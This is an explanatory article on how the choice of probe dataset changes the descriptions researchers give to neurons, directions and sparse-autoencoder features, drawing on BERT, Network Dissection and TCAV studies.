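# How the probe dataset shapes what interpretability researchers think a feature means

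## How a feature gets its description from a dataset

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models and image classifiers. A network learns its behaviour from data, and no programmer decides what each internal part, or feature, is for. To find out what a feature does, researchers usually run a large collection of texts or images, called the probe dataset, through the network and pick out the inputs to which the feature responds most strongly. They then write a description of the feature based on what those inputs have in common. Public catalogues now hold descriptions of millions of features.

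A feature's description, such as "song titles" or "bacteria", depends on the dataset as well as the network, although it looks like a fact about the network alone. The same researcher, looking at the same network, can describe a feature differently when using a different dataset.

### Activations, neurons, directions and dictionary features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer. A token's activations at any one layer form a vector, x.

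The simplest feature is a neuron, a single entry in such a list. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) calls each of the 768 entries in the final-layer vector of BERT, an early Google language model, a neuron, but *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reserves the term for the hidden units of a network's MLP layers, the blocks that alternate with its attention layers. In both uses, a neuron gives one number per input, and researchers say it "fires" when the number is high.

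A direction is any vector v with as many entries as the activation vector x. Its activation is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of v and x. A neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. To fit a concept direction, researchers collect examples with a concept (sentences in French, say) and examples without it, then look for the v that best separates the two groups. A linear classifier fitted to activations in this way is called a linear probe.

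Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them a poor unit to describe. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its space has dimensions. A space with 768 dimensions has at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, so if the network represents more features than that, some of them must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out another possible cause in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features can be at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap.

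Bricken and colleagues, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023, offered a different unit in place of the neuron, which they got from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, dₘ and tries to rebuild every activation vector from just a few of them:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, with almost all of the z's equal to zero.

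Here b is a constant vector and zⱼ is the activation of dictionary feature j. In a common version of the SAE, which *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses to find differences between language models, the z's are computed by multiplying x by a matrix and setting negative results to zero. Training reduces the squared error in the reconstruction of x, often with a penalty on the total size of the z's to keep most of them at zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses dictionaries in which fewer than 60 features are active at a time, even though some contain 131,000.

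Researchers hope that each entry will be an interpretable feature, which *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknowns, defines as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few entries, and the descriptions are written afterwards.

### The procedure, and where the data matter

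Describing a feature begins with choosing a probe dataset. Paulo and colleagues took 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, an open collection of training text, and cut them into passages of 256 tokens. Then they recorded when each feature of a large dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B model fired. About 15% of the features never fired, so nobody could have described them from this dataset. On the Pile, a text collection closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired. Passage length also mattered. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionary, 5% never fired.

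Researchers next select examples, traditionally those that activate the feature most strongly, often the top ten. These are only the strongest examples in the dataset, and other text can activate the feature much more strongly. Tigges and colleagues used their neuron descriptions to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Catalogues also store only a handful of examples per feature. *From Input to Output* (2026) looks at a dictionary feature for which the public catalogue Neuronpedia held 45 examples, dominated by the English word "the". A scan of the model's whole vocabulary found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of them present in the 45 examples. Together with related forms in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, these tokens suggested that the feature responds to expressions of location across languages. The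 missing tokens may well occur in the underlying corpus, but a person or model describing the feature from the stored examples would not see them.

Researchers can also draw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, which can change the description even when the corpus stays the same. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues got a description about buffers, things that separate or shield, from the top examples. Examples from the whole range added "buff", "buffs" and Buffy the television character, and this wider description was better at identifying passages that activate the feature (93% accuracy against 74%). For another feature, the top examples worked better. They gave a clear description about food and leftovers, with 89% accuracy, while a random sample gave a vague one about prepositions and possession that was barely better than chance.

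Then a person or a language model writes the description. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. They asked the model for a concise description, told it that it need not mention uninformative examples, and told it not to list possible interpretations. These instructions make sense for producing a readable catalogue, but they also push the model towards one tidy meaning per feature, whatever the examples contain.

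Where the words come from a fixed list of labels, as in much work on image networks, this step becomes a search. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as

ĉ = the c in C that maximises sim(f, c; D).

The feature f is a function that gives a number for every input, and it can be a neuron, a direction or a dictionary feature. C is the list of concepts, and each concept c is a function that gives the probability that the concept is present in an input. D is the probe dataset, and "sim" is some measure of agreement, such as the share of inputs on which feature and concept are both on or both off. Researchers would like to know how well f and c agree over all the inputs that matter, but they can only compute the agreement on D.

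The last step is to score the description. Typically, a second language model reads the description and predicts which unseen passages activate the feature. This catches descriptions that are vague or wrong. But if the unseen passages come from the same collection as the examples, a description that holds only in that collection will pass. A good score also shows only that the description predicts when the feature activates, not that the network uses the feature, a distinction Shi and colleagues insist on.

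For dictionary features, the text used to train the SAE also matters, because it helps determine which features exist to be described. Paulo and colleagues noticed that a 16,000-feature dictionary had far fewer rarely active features on RedPajama than a 131,000-feature dictionary for the same model. They suggest that the larger dictionary had learned more features specific to its training data. The probe dataset and the dictionary's training data are easy to confuse because a researcher may use the same collection for both, but changing the probe dataset is a different experiment from retraining the dictionary on other text.

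Some newer methods don't use the top examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one language model to turn a single activation vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. Data still affect the descriptions through the activations used in training.

### An invented example: bacteria and computer viruses

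Suppose a feature fires at 10 on every name of a bacterium, at 8 on every name of a computer virus, and at 0 on everything else. Suppose also that corpus A has 1,000 bacteria names and 50 computer virus names per million tokens. Corpus B has no bacteria names and 200 computer virus names per million tokens. A researcher takes a million tokens from each corpus, with each name in a separate passage, and reads the ten passages from each where the feature fires most strongly.

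In corpus A, the ten top-ranked passages all name bacteria, so the researcher describes the feature as "names of bacteria". A thousand passages about bacteria score 10, so a passage naming a computer virus would rank 1,001st at the earliest. In corpus B, the top ten all name computer viruses, so the researcher describes the same feature of the same network as "names of computer viruses".

Held-out passages from the home corpus would give no warning, as the share of the feature's firings that each description accounts for makes plain:

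| Description | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| "names of bacteria" (written from A) | 95% | 0% |
| "names of computer viruses" (written from B) | 5% | 100% |

More text of the same kind doesn't help either, because in a billion tokens of corpus A, a million bacteria names rank ahead of the first mention of a computer virus.

In corpus A, dropping the top-ten rule helps somewhat. Ten passages drawn at random from the 1,050 that activate the feature will include none about computer viruses about 61% of the time, and forty will include none about 14% of the time. Taking four passages from each tenth of the strength ranking works better because all the computer-virus passages are in the bottom tenth, so the chance of including at least one is about 93%. In corpus B, no sampling method will find a passage about bacteria.

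### Four readings of a changed description

A feature's description changes when the dataset changes. This has at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true of the same feature. They have quite different consequences for anyone relying on the description.

*The feature is polysemantic, and each dataset shows one part of it.* The invented example is of this kind. Both descriptions are true but incomplete, and the remedy is to combine them. Researchers disagree about how often real features are like this. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". For example, bacteria and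 computer viruses could count as two things or as one, agents of infection. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raised the distribution of prompts as an issue for results of this kind.

The count also depends on whether one looks at a feature's inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect on the output is simple, but its inputs seem to be an unrelated mix of software and scripture, and the automatic description of when it activates does not mention John.

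Descriptions of a feature can differ because of sampling noise. Two researchers who each draw ten random activating passages for the same feature from corpus A may well disagree about what it means, since only one set of ten in every two or three includes a mention of a computer virus. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with an uncertainty attached, and test it against explicit alternatives. Before attributing a difference to a new corpus, researchers can check for noise by drawing again from the original one. Comparing similar corpora also helps. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reasons that a feature may behave differently on Wikipedia and on the Pile because it is specific to a domain, but that this explanation is less plausible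 when the two corpora are both collections of general web text.

*The description names something that only accompanies the trigger in that dataset.* Yan and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and one of its neurons is thought to represent lung opacity but actually responds to markings specific to a hospital. If that hospital also supplies most of the images of cloudy lungs, "lung opacity" will predict the neuron's activity very well, even on held-out images from the same collection. It will fail on images from elsewhere. This is worse than the polysemantic case because the description is wrong rather than incomplete, so adding a second description won't fix it. To find out which of the two the neuron responds to, someone has to test it on cloudy lungs without the markings and clear lungs with them.

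When two dictionaries are trained on different data, a feature from one and a feature from the other are different objects, so there may be no single feature whose description has changed. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating an SAE as revealing "the" unique set of features in a network. Two dictionaries can both reconstruct the activations well and still divide them into different features.

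Even this reading needs a control, because dictionaries also differ when only the random starting point of training changes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that GPT-5, given only the descriptions, could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100. Descriptions of unstable features tended to be about the surface of words, such as prefixes, capital letters and punctuation, while those of stable features tended to be about how words work in a sentence. An experimenter who trains one dictionary on medical text and another on web text, and finds different features, therefore needs at least one more dictionary, trained on the same web text from a new starting point, to tell how much of the difference comes from the medical text.

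## The same BERT neurons read on four collections of text

The most direct way to see how much a feature's description depends on the probe dataset is to keep the network and feature fixed and change only the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google did this with BERT in 2021. Their first example is neuron 221.

Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about songs, including "Angel" by Eric Clapton and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. A sensible description would be "song titles", or perhaps "questions about what a quoted title means". In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences were about Everton football club's talks over a new stadium, a pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940, and a newsletter from the manager of the band Queen. All three begin with a date, and the neuron looks like a detector of historical events. In the top sentences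 from a collection of online novels, characters pulled a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

The team called this an "interpretability illusion". A researcher who looked only at the Quora questions would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

### Ten sentences at a time

The full study used 624,712 sentences: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering benchmark, 203,736 items from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from novels. BERT places a special marker at the front of every input, and the team used the marker's 768 final-layer activations to summarize the whole sentence, so each neuron gives one number per sentence rather than one per token.

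Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences, which were either the top-activating examples for a neuron, the top-activating examples for a random direction, or sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set and noted any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase like "coat of arms", or length. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not which of the three kinds of set they were judging. So they couldn't favour neurons over random directions, but an annotator who knows that the sentences come from novels may well look for things novels contain.

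| Ten sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Picked at random (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns changed with the collection. Top-ten sets from Quora showed exam questions and programming, those from Wikipedia showed census data and wars, and those from the novels showed flirtation and quoted speech. Patterns were also less common in the novels, where both annotators saw one in only 5 of the 12 sets, compared with 42 of 46 from the other collections.

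Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, where a neuron with a single meaning would have 1. This average is less reliable than it looks, because the 25 neuron sets in the table are spread over the four collections and only five come from Quora. If those sets are all the evidence, the annotators examined at most five neurons on all four collections.

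### Why the random directions matter

The annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons, and the patterns covered about as many sentences. There is no particular reason to expect a random direction to mean something, so a clear theme in the top ten is no evidence that a neuron is a better unit of description than any other direction in the same space. The samples are small, and a true gap of about 20 percentage points either way between neurons and random directions would still fit the data.

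Sentences picked at random produced far fewer patterns, so the patterns aren't just noise. Ranking sentences along a direction does group similar ones together, but this seems to be true of more or less any direction.

A stricter control replaces the trained network with one whose weights are still random. Méloux and colleagues cite reports that linear probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible-looking explanations for such networks. This control tests whether a result depends on training, whereas a comparison with random directions tests whether it depends on the choice of unit.

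### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the collections occupying separate regions of BERT's activation space. On a two-dimensional map of the sentences, the four collections formed distinct clusters, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The Quora sentences farthest along a direction therefore lie in a different part of the space from the sentences in the novels that are farthest along the same direction.

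The team also compared how strongly each collection's top ten sentences activated each neuron. Across all neurons, the two top tens had overlapping activation ranges for 38% of the pairs of collections. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one collection must have activated the neuron more strongly than all ten from the other. Pooling two such collections would produce a top ten drawn entirely from the stronger one and hide the other's pattern, as happened with the computer viruses in corpus A of the invented example.

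Separate regions explain why the patterns differ, but not why patterns appear at all. The team proposed that they appear because BERT puts similar sentences close together. The ten sentences at the far end of any direction are therefore often neighbours, and they resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. To test this, the team compared the similarities among the top ten sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top ten are a neighbourhood, the two distributions should overlap. The overlap was larger for directions with a pattern (0.026) than for directions without one (0.010), and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0004). Within each of the two Wikipedia collections, it was not significant at the 5% level. The team concluded that the patterns come primarily from local geometry.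 That may be right, but both scores are small for a measure that can reach 1, so they are better evidence that local geometry contributes to the patterns than that it is the main cause.

A few odd sentences also take up a large share of the rankings. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 different neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and several neurons had top tens full of nested quotation marks. Questions with quoted titles rank high for many neurons, which makes "song titles" look even weaker as a description of neuron 221. But outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the team left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

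The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator. Of the six annotators, the one who found the fewest averaged 0.56 patterns per direction, and the one who found the most averaged 1.6. In 15 of the 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences, at least one of the two annotators who read the set saw a pattern.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The team did find directions with a stable meaning. They distinguished three ways a model might represent a concept such as mathematics.

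If mathematics is a *global concept*, moving in a particular direction from any point in the activation space leads to more and more sentences about mathematics. If it is a *dataset-level concept*, this is true only in the region where the sentences of one dataset lie. If it is a *local concept*, sentences about mathematics cluster together, so the neighbours of one are likely to be about mathematics too, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

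The team looked for global concepts using single tokens as stand-ins, taking the 915 that occur at least 100 times in each collection. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences by activation, split the ranking into fifths and counted each token in each fifth. They called a neuron-token pair monotonic if the count always rose or always fell from each fifth to the next. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" becomes steadily rarer as neuron 275's activation rises.

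Five different counts can be ordered in 120 ways, two of which are monotonic, so an unrelated token has a 2/120, or 1.7%, chance of passing the test in one collection. The paper gives this figure as its baseline, but the chance of passing in several collections is much smaller if the collections are independent, because the probabilities multiply.

| Collections in which the pair is monotonic | Share of pairs observed | Share expected by chance |
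|---|---|---|
| One | 22.7–29.6% | 1.7% (1 in 60) |
| Two | 7.4–10.9% | 0.03% (1 in 3,600) |
| Three | 3.0–4.2% | 0.0005% (1 in 216,000) |
| All four | 1.9% | 0.000008% (1 in 13 million) |

The 768 neurons and 915 tokens form about 700,000 pairs. The team found that about 13,000 of these, or 1.9%, were monotonic in all four collections, whereas chance would most likely produce none. The 1.9% would look negligible next to the chance rate for a single collection, but that is the wrong baseline for a trend found in all four. About five in six of these pairs also trended in the same direction in every collection, compared with the one in eight expected if each trend were equally likely to go up or down.

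Global directions exist, but a trend in one collection is weak evidence of one. Only 6–8% of the pairs that were monotonic in any given collection were also monotonic in the other three. The true share is probably higher, because the test is strict. A token with 100 occurrences has only about 20 in each fifth, so a little noise can spoil the order. The tokens with the most trends were the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was", which are not the sort of thing people write in descriptions.

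Top-activating examples are a bad way to find such directions. Most sentences involve several concepts, so the top ten may share something other than the concept the direction tracks. The paper also describes a hypothetical direction that mixes ten global concepts. Its top ten might contain one sentence for each concept, in which case an annotator would see no pattern.

### How far the result reaches

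The study covers one model, which Google released in 2018, and mostly one layer. The team looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed the illusion occurs there too. They used one vector per sentence, whereas most later work describes features token by token. They suggested repeating the analysis with token-level activations and other models. Other researchers have since asked the same question about image networks and dictionary features.

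The result may not carry over to MLP neurons, because the neurons studied were entries in BERT's final-layer vector. Each hidden unit in an MLP layer passes through a nonlinear function, which gives some reason to expect concepts to line up with individual units. There is less reason to expect this of entries in the final-layer vector, so it isn't very surprising that they did no better than random directions.

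In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) sampled 924 neurons across all twelve layers of the same model, reading them at the position of a word rather than at the marker. For each neuron, they tried every word in BERT's vocabulary, then used optimisation to build an artificial input that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. The best real word produced only about 3% as much activation as the artificial input. This suggests that naming a neuron after the word that activates it most leaves out much of what it responds to, though the artificial inputs lay far from any real word and would never occur in text.

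### Would a more varied corpus solve it?

If narrow collections of text cause the illusion, a mixed corpus might prevent it. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argued that their work on the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models may avoid the illusion because they took their prompts from the Pile, which combines code, books, academic writing and other sources. For each neuron, they kept the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activated it most strongly. They checked 50 of these prompt sets, and every one drew on at least two parts of the Pile, most often four.

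They also studied only a narrow class of neurons, called "next-token neurons". A next-token neuron is an MLP neuron whose output weights closely match one word in the model's vocabulary, so the model becomes more likely to predict that word when the neuron fires. The word depends only on the weights, so it stays the same whatever text researchers choose.

Both points give some reason to expect less trouble, but the team didn't test this by reading the neurons on separate collections and comparing the results. Mixing sources doesn't help if text from one source always ranks highest, as it did in 62% of the BERT comparisons. Neo and colleagues acknowledge this risk for neurons that reach their maximum only in one kind of text. And the output weights show what a neuron does but not what activates it. Their neuron for predicting "number" receives its input from one attention head (a component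 that carries information between tokens) in phrases like "peaked at number one", and from another in phrases like "passport number". Researchers using music journalism would describe when this neuron fires quite differently from researchers using official forms.

### The 2026 argument that neurons are mostly clean

By 2023, many researchers had stopped using neurons as their unit of analysis. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper on SAEs said that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and Shone and Dunlap list the BERT result among the reasons for the move away from neurons. In 2026, several groups returned to them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing which parts of a model produce a given output.

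Cammarata's October essay reports that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata argues that much of what looks like polysemanticity develops from a single original use. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Two collections could then show two later uses of the same neuron, and a researcher who hadn't seen the original use would think them unrelated. It is harder to imagine an original use that connects song titles, dates and coat pockets.

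The companion study by Tigges and colleagues examined a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and counted "modes", which are groups of firings in which the neuron plays the same part in the network's computation. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic. The researchers treated the similarity of the texts within a mode as a secondary question, so a neuron can have a single mode and still get different descriptions on different text. One of their neurons responds mainly to Colorado and has a rare mode for tornadoes, and how often that mode appears must depend on how much of the corpus is about storms.

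Shone and Dunlap similarly turn from inputs to outputs, using models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that outputs are steadier because an MLP neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. Changing the probe dataset can't change that vector, but it can change what a researcher believes about when the neuron adds it, as with the neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and an evangelist. They also chose neurons, partly by their top-activating passages and descriptions, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the descriptions are good enough to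 be useful.

None of these headline figures comes from comparing readings of the same neuron on separate collections, so they don't contradict the 2021 finding. The choice of text remains a concern. Tigges and colleagues' 10-billion-token corpus is far larger than the BERT study's, but a larger corpus isn't necessarily more varied. Predictions from their descriptions of whether a neuron would fire on a passage were 95% accurate, but the comparison was random text, which contains few near misses. In a reply to both Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters suggested trying the results on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

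Part of the selection of text can happen inside the network. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many MLP blocks, so a neuron in one block never receives most of the corpus. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined two other models of this type, whose neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens the router sent them. When the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens into groups. They haven't run this check on the Goodfire model, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it is handling, and they haven't yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

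## Concept labels for image networks on two labelled image sets

The annotators in the BERT study could write down any pattern they noticed. Researchers who study image networks often choose from a fixed list of labels instead, and the list usually comes with the probe dataset. People have outlined objects such as horses, chairs and pool tables in the dataset's photographs, and a neuron's label has to be one of the things they outlined. Changing the dataset therefore changes the available labels as well as the images.

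### Labelling a neuron by overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built Broden, the probe dataset in *Network Dissection*, from several existing collections. It covers nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and for most of them it marks the exact pixels where the concept appears.

In the networks they studied, a neuron gives one number for each location in an image. The team found the cutoff that a neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across the whole dataset, and treated everything above the cutoff as the neuron's active region. They then scored every concept by its intersection over union (IoU) with that region:

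IoU(k, c) = (pixels in neuron k's active region that also have label c) ÷ (pixels in the active region, or with label c, or both)

Both counts cover the whole dataset. The neuron gets the label with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04. This is a low threshold, because an active region and a concept that cover equal areas need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. The team found that other thresholds changed the number of labelled neurons but not the ranking of networks.

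Human raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37%, compared with 82%. The team attributed this poor result to Broden having too few colours and textures. For a neuron in a layer between these two, a person had written "horizontal lines" and the method chose "crosswalk".

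Bau and colleagues also tested whether neurons are a better unit than other directions. When they randomly rotated a layer's activation space, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. But in BERT, annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. The two results come from very different networks and layers, and from very different tests. It is harder for a unit to match one outlined concept than for ten sentences to have something in common.

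### Fitting a direction to examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from a concept rather than a neuron. Their method is called TCAV, for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, a researcher fits a concept direction v at one layer, using photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. For each zebra photograph x, the researcher then computes

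S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the activation vector and h is the score that the rest of the network gives to "zebra". S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive, so 0.5 means that stripes have no consistent effect.

Any set of photographs yields a direction, even a meaningless one. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues refit the direction many times, typically 500, with new random photographs each time, and test whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. But the striped photographs stay the same, so the test can't show whether other striped photographs would give a different direction. The choice of photographs matters. When they sorted images of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came top, perhaps because the CEO photographs included suits.

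### The same scene classifier on ADE20k and Pascal

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to one network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used two parts of Broden as separate probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

They also tried a simple regression that predicts the network's output from the objects labelled in each image. For the hockey arena class, the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard on ADE20k, and plaything and road on Pascal. (The paper's introduction has "skate-board" instead of "scoreboard", apparently by mistake.) For the cornfield class, they were field, plant, sky and streetlight on ADE20k, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard on Pascal.

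Network Dissection gave similarly odd pairs. The last two columns of the table show how well each label scored on the other dataset.

| Neuron | Label on ADE20k (IoU) | Label on Pascal (IoU) | Pascal label's IoU on ADE20k | ADE20k label's IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| 185 | chair (0.077) | horse (0.153) | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) | 0.000 | 0.005 |
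| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV monitor (0.086) | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| 337 | water (0.072) | boat (0.109) | 0.031 | 0.053 |

Of the layer's 512 neurons, 123 got a label on both datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 60 of these (49%) got very different labels in the main text, but 69 (56%) in the appendix, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The higher figure is better supported because the appendix lists all 69 neurons. The list includes some debatable cases, such as two neurons labelled "car" on one dataset and "bus" on the other. It also leaves out neurons that got a label on only one dataset, even though their labelling changed too.

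### Were the neurons polysemantic?

If neuron 239 responds to both pool tables and horses, both labels are correct and each dataset revealed only one of the two concepts. The team tested this by checking each label's score on the other dataset. At least one label scored above 0.04 there in only 7 of the 69 cases, including the water and boat neuron. They concluded that polysemantic neurons did not explain the differing labels.

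The check is too weak for that conclusion, because a rare concept can score poorly even when the neuron responds to it reliably. For example, a neuron might fire on every horse, every pool table and nothing else, in a dataset where horses cover 0.01% of the pixels and pool tables 0.49%. Its active region is then 0.5% of the pixels, so "horse" scores 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 and fails the test.

Differences in wording cause another problem. ADE20k has "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" where Pascal has "bus", "airplane" and "train". The three Pascal words account for 18 of the 69 cases, and in all 18 they score zero on ADE20k, probably because the ADE20k annotators didn't use them. "TV monitor" also scores zero on ADE20k in all seven of its cases, perhaps for the same reason. The labels in these 25 cases still disagree, since "autobus" would have won on ADE20k if it had been the best match.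 But a zero score for "bus" doesn't show that the neuron ignores buses if the annotators never used that word.

Neuron 185 is more informative because rarity is a poor explanation for its "chair" score of only 0.011 in Pascal, where chairs appear in 13.5% of images. Perhaps horses activate the neuron more strongly and take up most of the top 0.5%, as bacteria crowded out computer viruses in the invented example. Or the neuron may respond to something that appears with chairs in ADE20k and with horses in Pascal, such as thin legs, in which case both labels are wrong. The overlap scores can't distinguish these possibilities, so someone would have to check how strongly the neuron responds to each kind of image, or make test images that vary one thing at a time.

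### How two accurate directions can be almost perpendicular

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted directions for 32 concepts on each dataset. The directions worked well on their own datasets, with an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it.

Yet the two directions for the same concept were, on average, nearly perpendicular. The team measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The main text gives an average of 0.078 and the summary table a mean of 0.087. The 32 values in the appendix show that the first figure is the median and the second is the mean. A cosine of 0.087 is an angle of about 85 degrees. Even the most similar pair, for "ceiling", was about 75 degrees apart.

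Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, and 29 of the 32 pairs had a positive cosine. The paired directions therefore seem to be related, but only weakly. The team doesn't report the cosine between directions fitted on two halves of ADE20k, which would show how much of the gap is sampling noise.

A direction can identify a concept accurately by relying mostly on other things that appear with it. Suppose one entry of the activation vector tracks rocks, another mountains and a third the sea. In dataset A, rocks usually appear on mountains, and the average image with rocks differs from the average image without them by (1, 3, 0). In dataset B, rocks usually appear on beaches, and the difference is (1, 0, 3). Both directions can pick out rocks in their own dataset, but their cosine similarity is only 0.1, because each gives the rocks'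 usual setting three times the weight of the rocks themselves.

The directions can differ even when the concept always has the same effect, because a classifier also adjusts its weights to cancel irrelevant variation. Let t be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and let n be some irrelevant variation, such as lighting.

| | Activations | Direction that recovers t exactly |
|---|---|---|
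| Dataset A | (t + n, n) | (1, −1) |
| Dataset B | (t + n, −n) | (1, 1) |

The concept moves the activations along (1, 0) in both datasets. Each classifier is perfect on its own data, but their directions are perpendicular. If a researcher applies the direction from A to B, the result is t + 2n, which is useless when n is large.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) showed in *Navigating Neural Space* that this happens in real networks. They added known concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on skin photographs, and measured how the activations changed. Linear classifiers separated the images better than the difference between the two groups' averages did, but the classifiers' directions were further from the measured change in every layer tested. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents the concept. Using the difference of averages would fix the lighting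 example but not the rocks example. Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression, so both effects could have contributed to their low cosines.

### Base rates and the contents of the pictures

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible, and point to base rates, the share of images in which a concept appears. Dogs are in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, which may well be why "dog" appeared in the explanation of cornfields only when Pascal was used.

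Base rates are a less convincing explanation of the cosines. The 32 concepts do not include "dog" but do include "chair", which has similar base rates in the two datasets (16.7% in ADE20k and 13.5% in Pascal). Yet the cosine between its two directions is only 0.034. The concept's surroundings may matter more. The team noticed that bedroom images in Pascal are often close views of a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. Such differences could change the chair direction even if chairs were equally common in both datasets.

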